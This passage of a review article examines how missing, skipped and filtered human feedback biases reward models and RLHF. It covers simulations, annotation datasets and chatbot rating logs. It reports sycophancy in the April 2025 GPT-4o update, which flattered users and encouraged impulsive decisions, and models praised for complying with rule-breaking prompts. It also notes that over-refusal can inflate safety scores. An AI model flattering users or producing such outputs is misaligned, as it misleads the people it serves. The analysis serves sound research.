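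The training steps don't favor the true explanation. If p × t already matches the copy rate for some kind of answer, the average share that training treats as liked is

pt + (1 − pt) × p(1 − t) / (1 − pt) = pt + p(1 − t) = p

The first network's target is therefore the value it already predicts, and the same calculation for the second network gives t. Any pair of values with the right product is stable. The formulas are also symmetrical, so swapping p and t leaves the fit unchanged, and the formulas don't determine which network represents liking and which represents copying.

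In practice the outcome depends on the networks' starting values, on which patterns they learn most easily, and on when training stops. The default underlying language model may also help, because it is itself a reward model and its internal representation may already separate good answers from bad. That can't be the whole explanation, because ImplicitRM also beat the naive method on PKU-SafeRLHF with five general-purpose models from the Qwen3 and LLaMA2 families.

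Outside information could settle the question. If liking depended on one set of features and copying on another, the log would show how each varies, but not the overall level of either. A random sample of explicit ratings could supply the level, as ratings of randomly chosen songs did for LaunchCast.

The simulation didn't test the method this way. Wang and colleagues criticize older methods for assuming that users are equally likely to act on every answer they like. But in the simulation their appendix describes, the chance of an action depends only on whether the answer is good. The researchers then hide copies of good answers at random until the desired share remains, so every good answer has the same chance of being copied. With enough data, even the naive method would learn each answer's true chance of being liked, multiplied by a constant. It would rank the answers correctly and get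 only the scale wrong, which R² penalizes.

This also weakens the evidence from a second ablation. When Wang and colleagues froze the network that estimates t, R² fell to 0.22, 0.39 and 0.65 on the three datasets. They conclude that the chance of acting varies between answers. In this simulation it doesn't vary between good answers, so a more likely explanation is that the frozen network had the wrong values.

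They also used the reward models to train two chatbots to refuse harmful requests. The table shows the share of responses that another language model judged safe on three benchmarks.

| Chatbot and reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B), naive | 84% | 90% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), ImplicitRM | 93% | 97% | 88% |
| Qwen3 (4B), naive | 91% | 92% | 81% |
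| Qwen3 (4B), ImplicitRM | 98% | 99% | 90% |

A wrong scale should matter little here, because reinforcement learning depends mostly on how responses to the same prompt compare. The gains suggest that the reward models also ranked responses differently, though it's unclear from the ablation how much of this is due to the formula. The judge counted every refusal as safe, so a chatbot that had become more reluctant to answer any prompt would also score higher. The reported scores don't include the chatbots before this training, so they don't show how much either reward model improved safety.

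### Simulated thumbs ratings

Morandi and Viswanathan tested their correction for thumbs ratings, which relies on prior beliefs about who rates, on 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback. They counted an answer as satisfactory if GPT-4 had scored it 7 or more out of 10, which made 62.5% of the answers satisfactory.

They sorted the prompts into 18 topics and simulated the ratings. For each topic, they randomly chose a rate between 2% and 12% at which satisfied users left ratings, then multiplied it by a random factor between 1 and 10 to get the rate for dissatisfied users. All simulated ratings were honest.

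| Method | Estimated share satisfactory |
|---|---|
| True share | 62.5% |
| Raw average of ratings | 26.2% |
| IPW, using each topic's overall rating rate | 37.9% |
| Bayesian model, MAR within each topic | 36.4% |
| Bayesian model, same two rating rates in every topic | 84.7% |
| Bayesian model, informed priors on rating rates | 54.8% |

The model mentioned earlier that missed by 26 points assumes MAR within each topic. Assuming the same rating rates in every topic made the estimate 22 points too high instead. The informed model let the rates vary by topic but used prior expectations that about 7% of satisfied users rate and that dissatisfied users rate about 2.5 times as often. It used no comparable prior expectation about quality.

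Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the simulation 50 times with new rating rates. The informed model's 95% interval contained the true share every time, but it was typically 40 points wide. The interval from the model that assumed MAR within topics was typically only 6 points wide and never contained the true share. A 40-point interval can give a developer reason not to trust the raw average, but it would seldom show whether a product had improved by 5 points.

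As expected, these two models fit the data almost equally well. On a standard test of how well they predict held-out data, they scored −133.6 and −134.7, a difference within the margin of error.

The informed model also had an advantage because its prior is centered at exactly 7%, the average simulated rating rate for satisfied users. The simulations varied how much more often dissatisfied users rate, but not this baseline. The table shows the resulting errors in percentage points.

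| Largest factor for dissatisfied users | Raw average | IPW | Informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal rates) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

When satisfied and dissatisfied users rated equally often, the informed model did worse than the raw average and much worse than IPW, because it corrected for a bias that wasn't there. A developer therefore needs to know which row applies to choose a method.

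A wrong baseline can distort the estimate, as in the earlier log of 1,000 chatbot answers. The log has 12 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down, and satisfied users actually rate 2% of the time. If we ignore topics and sampling error, the most plausible share of satisfactory answers under the default priors is about 30%, but the true share is 60%. Recentering the priors with Morandi and Viswanathan's shortcut would give 50%, as shown earlier.

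Their method also creates missing data. The software that grouped prompts into topics couldn't place 49% of the answers, and the authors dropped them, arguing that forcing unusual prompts into topics would make the estimates less reliable. But a developer who dropped such answers would know only how good the answers to common kinds of request were, and chatbots may fail most on unusual ones.

### From simulated users to real ones

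Simulation is good at showing that a method fails. If IPW by topic is off by 25 points when users are honest and follow a simple rule, a developer has no reason to trust it with real users whose satisfaction affects whether they rate. A success is weaker evidence because the same researchers usually choose both the rule that hides the data and the method that recovers them. ImplicitRM and the informed priors, for example, both worked in settings that suited them.

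The experiments use conflicting rules for when people give feedback. Schnabel and colleagues made people more likely to rate what they like, while Morandi and Viswanathan made dissatisfied users at least as likely to rate as satisfied ones. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, disliked answers never produce feedback. Each rule is plausible for some product, but none makes people least likely to respond when their opinion is neutral, which is how LaunchCast listeners described their own behavior.

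Simulated users are also simpler than real ones. In UltraFeedback, a user counts as satisfied when GPT-4 scored the answer highly, and GPT-4 may give high scores to long answers that a person in a hurry would abandon. Morandi and Viswanathan also decide separately for each answer whether it gets a rating. In a real product, one enthusiast might rate dozens of answers while most people rate none. Ratings from the same person tend to be similar, so an interval that covers the true value in all 50 simulations could still be too narrow with real users.

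A developer could make a simulation more realistic by first measuring how often users rate responses they like and responses they dislike. For LaunchCast, 400 listeners' ratings of randomly chosen songs were enough to estimate how the chance of a rating changed with the listener's opinion. A chatbot developer with a similar sample could build the estimated rates into a simulation and test correction methods on it. The rates might change when the developer redesigns the rating button or releases a new model, so the developer would need to collect a new sample from time to time.

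## Skipping, quitting and filtering in paid annotation

Paid annotators can skip individual items or quit the job entirely, and developers can then filter out some of the completed work. Researchers have measured quitting much better than skipping, and mostly in tasks other than comparing chatbot answers.

### Workers who leave before finishing

For *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021) paid US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $2 to judge 11 mostly political statements. Workers first answered questions about their age, income and politics and took a short reasoning test. For each statement, they then gave a verdict, found a web page to support it, and rated the statement on seven further scales. Of 681 workers, 200 finished (29%), 355 quit (52%) and 126 failed the quality checks too many times (18%). About half of those who quit left straight after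 the questionnaire, before judging any statements.

The judgments alone don't show that 481 people dropped out or failed. Each statement needed ten verdicts, and other workers replaced those who left, so the 200 finishers supplied all 2,200 judgments. Most of the workers' comments said they had enjoyed the task, which Soprano and colleagues count as a sign of careful work. But the comment box came at the end, so people who disliked the task enough to quit never reached it.

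Soprano (2023), in *In Crowd Veritas*, ran a longer version of the task for the same pay, adding two questionnaires and a question about how much workers liked each speaker. Of 2,742 workers, 302 finished (11%), 2,065 quit (75%) and 375 failed the checks (14%). Nearly all the quitters left at the first statement. Soprano suggests that the extra questions put people off. This is plausible, but workers were not randomly assigned to the short or long version.

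Among workers who did not quit, the failure rate rose from 39% (126 of 326) to 55% (375 of 677). Soprano concludes instead that people who submitted work were less likely to fail, because failures fell from 18% to 14% of all workers, including those who quit.

These quitting rates are not unusual for this kind of work. In a similar task on claims about the pandemic, about 87% of workers quit, and 85% of those who quit did so before judging a single statement (*The COVID-19 Infodemic*, 2020).

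### Why a quitting rate does not show MNAR

In the 2021 study, 71% of the 681 workers dropped out. This causes no bias if they would have given the same mix of verdicts as the finishers. But if half of the finishers' verdicts were "true", the share of "true" verdicts had everyone finished could be anywhere from 15% to 85%, and the dropout rate doesn't show where in that range it lies.

The timing of the dropouts slightly reduces the concern about bias, because workers who leave right after a questionnaire are probably reacting to the length of the task or the pay rather than avoiding a verdict. They could still differ from finishers in ways that matter. For example, people with little interest in politics might leave more often and also trust politicians less.

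A first check is to compare the quitters' backgrounds with the finishers'. Because the questionnaire came first, the researchers should have this information for many of the quitters. Soprano and colleagues report that 46% of the finishers considered themselves Democrats and 28% Republicans, but their analysis of abandonment doesn't give these figures for the quitters. If Republicans had quit more often, the data would not be MCAR, and weighting by party would remove the bias only if the data were MAR given party. A longer questionnaire gives researchers more to compare but may also make more people quit.

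Randomly assigning content can show whether the material causes people to leave. Suppose a project randomly splits 1,000 workers into two equal groups. The first statement one group sees flatters their own party, and the first statement the other group sees criticizes it. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second quit, the criticism caused the difference. But the quit rates don't show how the workers who left would have judged the statements. Some of the offended workers might have called the criticism false, while others might have left to avoid admitting it was true. To find out, the project would have to contact a random sample of quitters and pay them to judge the statements they skipped.

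Some researchers have asked workers why they quit. In *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016), workers looked for faults in computer code. Of the 106 who explained why they quit, 69 found the task too difficult, 11 too long and 7 too boring. The researchers compared quitting over difficulty with the length of the code, which an analyst can adjust for, as with prompt length in the earlier examples. The explanations are incomplete because they come only from quitters who were willing to give one.

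Quitting can also depend on how well a person is doing. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) describes an experiment with 267 workers who knew they needed an approval rating of 96%. 200 of them stopped working once their rating fell below that threshold. The requester has the ratings, so an analyst could account for them.

A similar rule could do more damage in preference annotation, where there is often no right answer. If a project scored annotators by how often they agreed with the majority and showed them their scores, people with minority tastes would see their scores fall and might leave, and their preferences would then be missing not at random (MNAR).

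### What the preference datasets record

Outsiders have to rely on each dataset's documentation to learn how often annotators skipped comparisons. The table covers six well-known datasets. "Not established" means that the question is open, though the developers may have kept records.

| Dataset | How annotators could decline | Number of skips | What the developers left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | Not established | Not established | Comparisons with the weakest level of preference |
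| OpenAssistant (2023) | Guidelines say to skip a reply whose validity the rater can't determine | Not established | Spam, and messages that moderators deleted |
| HelpSteer (2023) | Not established | Not established | About 20% of prompts, and annotations that failed review |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | "Neither response is valid" | Not established | Pairs with any such vote, outlying votes, unsafe content |
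| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | "Neither response is valid" | Not established | The same, and pairs with wide disagreement |
| PRISM | Not established | Not established | Not established |

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, chose between two responses at each turn and marked how strongly they preferred their choice. Anthropic's researchers kept a comparison only if the worker marked a preference stronger than the weakest option, then treated all the remaining preferences as equally strong. Dropping the close calls exaggerates small reward gaps, as shown earlier. The researchers' account of the data collection doesn't give the number dropped, so users of the dataset can't estimate the size of the effect.

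"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" describes choosing workers who wrote varied and sophisticated conversations, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. Workers were not filtered by agreement. At one stage about 20 people had supplied roughly 80% of the data, so the habits of two or three of them could noticeably change which comparisons are missing.

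OpenAssistant, which relied on more than 13,500 volunteers, is a useful contrast with paid work. Under its guidelines, volunteers should skip a classification if they can't determine whether a reply is valid, and should not rate a reply if they are unsure that it is accurate. They should not skip a label merely because a reply is spam. These rules are sensible, but they mean that ratings of replies on obscure subjects come from people who felt sure of their judgment, rightly or not.

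*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) also describes how the project limited the data lost when volunteers quit. The team split the work into single steps, such as writing one message or ranking one set of replies, and saved each step as it came in, so volunteers who left early still contributed whatever they had finished. In the truthfulness studies, by contrast, workers had to complete all 11 statements to be paid. The OpenAssistant team also published the spam as a separate file, and kept the deleted messages but did not export them for training.

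Nvidia's developers removed material at several points while building the HelpSteer datasets. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes a first round in which they discarded about a fifth of the prompts before annotation and then removed annotations that failed their criteria, leaving 37,120 samples. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that they excluded harmful content, profanity and personal information while collecting HelpSteer2. A reward model trained only on such data has no examples of how people compare answers to dangerous requests. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues publicly released some samples that they did not use to train their own reward models. This is good practice because other researchers can check what the exclusion changed.

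None of these studies or datasets shows what people who skipped a pair of model answers would have chosen, which is the evidence that would matter most. The nearest evidence comes from opinion polls, where adding an "I don't know" option can greatly change the distribution of answers. This could be because people who take the option hold different opinions from the rest, or because they have no opinion and answer arbitrarily when forced. The claim that annotators skip in ways that distort reward models is therefore only a reasonable inference from the mathematics and from other fields.

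Some evidence also favors allowing skips. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues cite research in which letting people reject comparisons they were unsure about reduced labeling noise. They knew of no attempt to measure how fatigue biases feedback for reinforcement learning, though survey researchers have found that people answer quite differently late in a long questionnaire. If a project always presents the same prompts last, annotators will be most tired when they reach those prompts, and will probably skip them most often.

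### Deleting pairs on which annotators disagree

Deleting pairs on which annotators disagree creates missing data by design. Suppose a developer collects three independent judgments of each pair and keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. If 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B, all three choose A with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and all three choose B with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. The developer keeps 28% of such pairs, and A wins 77% of those.

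Under the Bradley-Terry model, the effect has a simple form. Requiring n annotators to agree raises the odds of a recorded win to the nth power, so

fitted gap = n × true gap

In the example, the gap rises from 0.41 to 1.22. Like dropping close calls, this filter exaggerates gaps without reversing them. It also keeps 25% of pairs on which opinion is evenly divided, compared with 73% of pairs with a 90% majority, so the reward model gets the least data on the questions where people disagree most.

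The HelpSteer3 rule has a similar but milder effect. Wang and colleagues kept the three annotations of each pair that agreed most closely and excluded the pair if even those were too far apart. For example, five annotators might score a pair −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The rule keeps the three negative scores, so the pair counts as a clear win for the first response, although two of the five people preferred the second.

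Merging votes can hide disagreement even when the pair stays in the dataset. Kilcher and colleagues used a voting method to combine several people's rankings into one. In their example, two people rank the replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. The merged ranking is A, B, C, which doesn't show that one of the three people preferred B to A.

The main argument for filtering is that some annotations are worthless. If 70% of attentive annotators prefer response A to response B, but 30% of the labels come from people clicking at random, A's recorded share falls to 64%. Removing the random clicks restores the 70%, provided that inattentive people would have had the same preferences as everyone else. Wang and colleagues justify excluding pairs with wide disagreement on the related ground that either the task was too subjective or annotators had missed something important. But these two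 cases call for different treatment. A missed factual error is noise, but a subjective question has no single right answer, so the dataset should record the disagreement.

Real disagreement seems to be common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations of each pair of responses, mostly to open-ended requests from real users. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in about 39% of pairs, even after the researchers set aside cases with only ties and slight preferences. A developer who deleted all these pairs would lose most of the evidence about what different users want.

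A better way to find careless annotators is to test them on questions with clear answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, mixed such "golden questions" into ordinary preference work and paid a bonus to people who did well on them. The questions had to resemble the rest of the task and have nearly certain answers. In experiments on the recruitment platform Prolific, golden questions revealed annotators' behavior better than standard attention checks did. This method can remove someone who clicks at random without penalizing anyone for an unusual opinion on a contested question. It depends on choosing the golden questions well, and the researchers used a reward model to help find them, so a preference the model had learned by mistake could become a "correct" answer.

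### Removing inconsistent annotators

Developers can also remove people who contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such contradictions in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. One PRISM annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a person's ratings of two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points about 17% of the time, though this figure is based on only three such pairs of prompts.

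They then tested how filtering annotators would change the majority verdicts. For each annotator, they measured how much the ratings varied among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. They treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency. In a simulation, they repeatedly drew five annotators and recorded whether most of them rated a prompt above 50. They ran it with all annotators, the more consistent half, and the less consistent half.

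Ghafouri and colleagues state that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changes the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix reports that 17 labels changed when they used only the consistent half of annotators, and 11 when they used only the inconsistent half. If the 18.6% refers to the 17 changes alone, there were about 91 prompts. If it combines both counts, there were about 150 prompts, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed only about 11% of the labels. They don't reconcile these figures. In either case, the filter removed half of the annotators, which is much more drastic than dropping a few unreliable ones.

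Filtering for consistency mostly deletes lenient ratings, because the consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Weighting would not correct for this, because age, education, politics and the other traits the researchers tried hardly predicted who was inconsistent. A reward model trained on the filtered ratings would probably refuse more requests.

That is an improvement only if the ratio measures carelessness, and there is reason to doubt that it does. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in severity. A careful annotator might give 10 to a question about the warning signs of self-harm and 95 to a request for methods, which makes their ratings vary a lot within one theme. An annotator who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm looks very consistent. The filter may therefore favor annotators who rate by topic over those who judge each request.

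Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models. Critics argue that a developer can keep every annotator and estimate how noisy each one is. They reply that arbitrary answers and real but changeable opinions need different treatment, and that a single noise estimate doesn't separate the two. Their cheapest proposal, which seems useful whoever is right, is to show annotators a few items a second time, after at least 20 others. Repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 budget and would directly measure how often annotators contradict themselves.

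### Annotators under strain

An annotator's judgment might also change over the course of the job. Elena Kopteva and Vitaliy Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (current version September 2026) that prolonged stress may lead annotators to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They present this as a hypothesis. Most of the evidence they cite for psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

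Their arithmetic shows why the effect would matter if it existed. Suppose 20% of annotations come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 points more likely to choose the comforting answer. If opinion is otherwise evenly divided, that answer wins 53% of comparisons, and the reward model learns a reward gap of 0.12 in its favor. Shared working conditions also make the estimate less precise than it looks. If annotators work in groups of 200 and their answers have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for preference annotation.

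Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that an annotator's preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing material. Testing this requires a developer's internal records. Outsiders could check whether models respond with unusually strong validation to prompts about grief or loneliness but not to factual questions. The planned pilot study would do this with 200 prompts and three versions of Tulu 3, an open model. It can test whether the measurements work, but not whether strain on annotators caused any pattern it finds. GPT-4o, not people, rated the new comparisons used to train one of those versions.

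Quitting would complicate even the test with internal records. If the people most affected by distressing material left within a month, the remaining annotators might show no change in their preferences, even though many of those who left had changed. Average preferences could also shift because the mix of annotators changed, even if no individual's preferences did. Comparing each annotator's later choices with their own earlier ones would address this second problem, but a developer would still need to follow up with the people who left to address the first.

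## Voluntary ratings and abandoned conversations in deployed chatbots

Developers' figures show that chatbot users almost never use the rating buttons, but the figures include much less about how the few who do differ from everyone else.

### How often users rate

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analyzed nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use internally. Their sample had 372 users and about 36,000 turns. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) gives figures for Asta, a set of tools that find and summarize papers. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to a message.

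| Product | Signal | How often users gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's coding assistant | Thumbs up or down | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| Asta | Thumbs up or down | Under 2% of reports |
| Meta AI | Love reaction | About 0.1% of messages |

The two Google figures describe the same 200 or so clicks, so rates from different products are comparable only if they use the same unit. On a comparison site such as Arena, the equivalent figure is votes divided by conversations. The number of votes alone doesn't show how many visitors read two answers and left without voting.

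People give feedback far more often when a study asks them to. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a deployment in which participants were supposed to submit feedback after each completed analysis. They sent 96 submissions for 111 conversations. The researchers did not read the conversations, to protect privacy, so they couldn't tell whether the ones without feedback were analyses that participants hadn't rated or were unrelated to the study.

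There is little direct evidence about who the raters are. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 to learn who submits feedback and why. More than three-quarters of respondents were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men. But the researchers recruited through social media, AI forums and a paid survey platform, and people recruited this way may be younger and more often male than ChatGPT's users in general. People who answer a survey about feedback are also likely to be unusually willing to give it.

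Han and colleagues report that Love reactions cluster in recommendations, personal writing and emotional conversations with the chatbot, and that users often add one to end a chat warmly. They trained a reward model on a million responses, labeling each 1 if it had received a Love reaction and 0 if not. A correct answer about taxes would usually be labeled 0. The model's score therefore combines how likely users are to like an answer with how likely they are to react to it, and the same mixture makes copied answers hard to interpret.

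Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions during live tests. This shows that the model predicts these reactions, but not that it predicts satisfaction. Han and colleagues did find that new users who gave more Love reactions on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in their second week. But the model gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped. When the team gave Love reactions a large weight in training, users gave 28% more of them, but the chatbot's scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Optimizing too strongly for Love reactions could also produce a chatbot that kept repeating affectionate goodbyes.

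### A recorded 34% and a corrected 83%

Morandi and Viswanathan cite a production system that looked 34% good from its ratings and 83% good after correction. They attribute these figures to *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), a defensive publication, which puts an invention on record so that nobody else can patent it.

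The 34% is a simple count of recorded approval, but the 83% depends on a model. Under the odds rule for thumbs ratings, 34% recorded approval means 83% true approval only if dissatisfied users rate about 9.5 times as often as satisfied ones. If they rate 2.5 times as often, the default assumption in Morandi and Viswanathan's informed model, true approval is 56%.

The method in the defensive publication doesn't estimate that ratio. According to Morandi and Viswanathan, its core is the model that assumes MAR within each topic, which missed the true value by 26 points in their simulation. Adjusting for differences between topics alone can still produce a large correction. Suppose five-sixths of answers are routine and 95% of them are satisfactory, while the other sixth are difficult and only 23% are satisfactory. If users rate difficult answers 28 times as often, recorded approval is 34% and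 true approval is 83%. A ratio of 28 is realistic for this system, since Morandi and Viswanathan report differences of more than 28 to 1 between types of interaction.

The result still depends on the assumption about ratings within each topic. The same log would imply 92% approval if dissatisfied users were five times as likely as satisfied users to rate within both groups, and 67% if satisfied users were five times as likely. Morandi and Viswanathan leave a test on a real deployment with known labels to future work. The ratings may well have made the system look much worse than it was, but nobody appears to have checked the 83% estimate against users' own verdicts.

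### When people leave a conversation

Dropout is informative when the chance of leaving depends on the thing being measured. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot and half are satisfied. After one turn, 80% of the dissatisfied users and 20% of the satisfied ones leave. That leaves 10 dissatisfied users and 40 satisfied ones, so satisfaction among those remaining is 80%, though nobody has changed their mind. If the same percentages leave after the next turn, 2 dissatisfied and 32 satisfied users remain, and satisfaction reaches 94%. A developer who compared ratings at successive turns would think that users became more satisfied as the conversation went on.

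Some users leave a conversation because they are dissatisfied, and others because they got what they wanted. If 100 users start out evenly split between satisfied and dissatisfied, and 80% of the satisfied users and 20% of the dissatisfied ones leave after the first turn, satisfaction among those remaining is 20%. With the percentages reversed, it is 80%. Fifty users leave in both cases, so the dropout rate doesn't indicate the direction of the bias.

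In real chatbot logs, both frustrated and satisfied users leave conversations. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) classified messages that people sent to ChatGPT and found that expressions of frustration were among the strongest predictors that a user would not continue, while messages of thanks often came at the end of a successful exchange.

At Google, unhappy users seem to have stayed longer. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the tone of every message after a user's first. Conversations with a negative tone averaged about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones. Developers who need working code have a reason to keep trying. But part of the difference arises because users have more chances to sound annoyed in a longer conversation. If every follow-up message had an 8% chance of being negative, 22% of conversations with three follow-ups would include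 a negative message, as would 53% of those with nine.

A third of the Google conversations had only one user message, so they had no later message whose tone could be judged. Those users may have received a perfect answer or given up.

Nam and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.15 between a user's average tone in one four-week period and whether the user returned in the next. But they included only people with more than 10 requests, a cutoff based on the median, which excluded most people who tried the assistant briefly and abandoned it. The true relationship between frustration and quitting could be stronger.

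Asta's users also often returned after poor results. A language model rated the quality of reports from one of the tools, and the return rate was 62% after high-quality reports and 55% after low-quality ones. Some users may return because they have no better tool.

Following up with a sample of the people who left would show the direction of the bias. The developer would need to use email or another channel to reach people who never open the chatbot again, and some of them would not respond.

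### Feedback in the next message

Users who never rate an answer may still show what they thought of it by what they type next. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such feedback in two public collections of conversations. WildChat users received free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M was collected from Chatbot Arena, where many people go to test models.

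Annotators read 109 conversations from two samples and labeled each user message after the first. A message could contain positive feedback, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, correcting it, or asking for something the answer lacked. In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second user messages contained feedback. From the fifth user message onward, 109 of 111 messages across both samples did. Positive feedback was rare.

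Nam and colleagues found a positive or negative tone in only about 8% of turns. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. A polite request to label the axes of a chart is neutral in tone, but Liu, Zhang and Choi count it as negative feedback because the first chart was incomplete. Their samples also overrepresent feedback. Every conversation had a second user message, so people who left after one answer are absent, and the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier project that had selected messages containing feedback.

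For larger samples, GPT-4o-mini detected the feedback. On the hand-labeled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged had none. The detector therefore adds missing data, since a complaint it overlooks is counted as no feedback.

Liu, Zhang and Choi then tested whether the feedback could improve two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. In the simplest method, they trained the models towards answers that users had praised and away from answers that users had criticized. In the other methods, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers for the models to imitate. The table shows results for models trained on WildChat data and tested on two benchmarks: MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users.

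| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticized answers | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

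Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench. On WildBench, it gave worse results than the other kinds of new answer, and Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. One explanation Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest is that WildBench users already state clearly what they want, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows their requests less closely. A complaint also expresses one person's wishes, and users who were happy with the original kind of answer had little reason to say so.

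Training on random prompts worked at least as well as training on prompts that drew complaints in six of eight comparisons across both datasets, both models and both benchmarks. Complaints were therefore not a reliable guide to which prompts were worth training on. Most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model.

In the LMSYS data, many of the praised answers were responses to prompts that tried to get the model to break its rules, and users praised the model for complying. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would reward some of the model's failures.

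### Who shares conversations

Outside researchers often depend on chats that people have agreed to share. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes several ways of collecting these chats, and each leaves out different conversations.

ShareGPT, a defunct browser plugin, collected over 400,000 ChatGPT conversations and published 90,000 of them. Users had to click a button to share each one, so the collection probably overrepresents chats they found impressive or funny. WildChat and Arena avoid this selection by recording chats from everyone who accepts the terms, but they attract people who want free access or enjoy testing models.

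Once installed, the ShareLM plugin automatically records chats on supported sites. Users can pause the recording, and they have 24 hours to delete a conversation before it leaves their computer. The terms also ask them not to share identifying or sensitive details. These are good protections, but they probably leave conversations about illness, money or relationships underrepresented. A deleted chat never reaches the server, so researchers have no row marking it as missing (R = 0). In a trial with ten people, half said they had used the plugin's menu to rate or delete conversations. With users' consent, the plugin could report the number of deletions without any of the text, which would at least show how much is missing.

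### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

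The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

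Before release, some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, though none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released it and later called that the wrong decision.

The case is good evidence that ratings are a poor proxy for what a chatbot should do, but it doesn't show that nonrandomly missing ratings were the cause. Even if every user had rated every answer, flattering answers might still have been rated higher, because many people enjoy flattery when they read it. That would be a problem with what ratings measure.

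Missing ratings may have made the model more sycophantic if, for example, people who disliked the flattery closed the window while people who enjoyed it pressed thumbs-up. In its account, OpenAI doesn't report how often each group left ratings or give results for the thumbs signal alone. A developer could test whether missing ratings are the main problem by training one model on volunteered ratings and another on ratings from randomly chosen users, nearly all of whom responded. If both models became sycophantic, missing ratings would not be the main problem.

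### Ratings of Claude in 2024 and 2025

In a more recent study from Anthropic, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined over 500,000 rated interactions with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments or take over personal decisions. These conversations had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

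However, approval was well below average when the conversation showed signs of distortion, often including regret, after users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgments. It stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Someone who regrets a message a week later has usually already rated the conversation or left it unrated.

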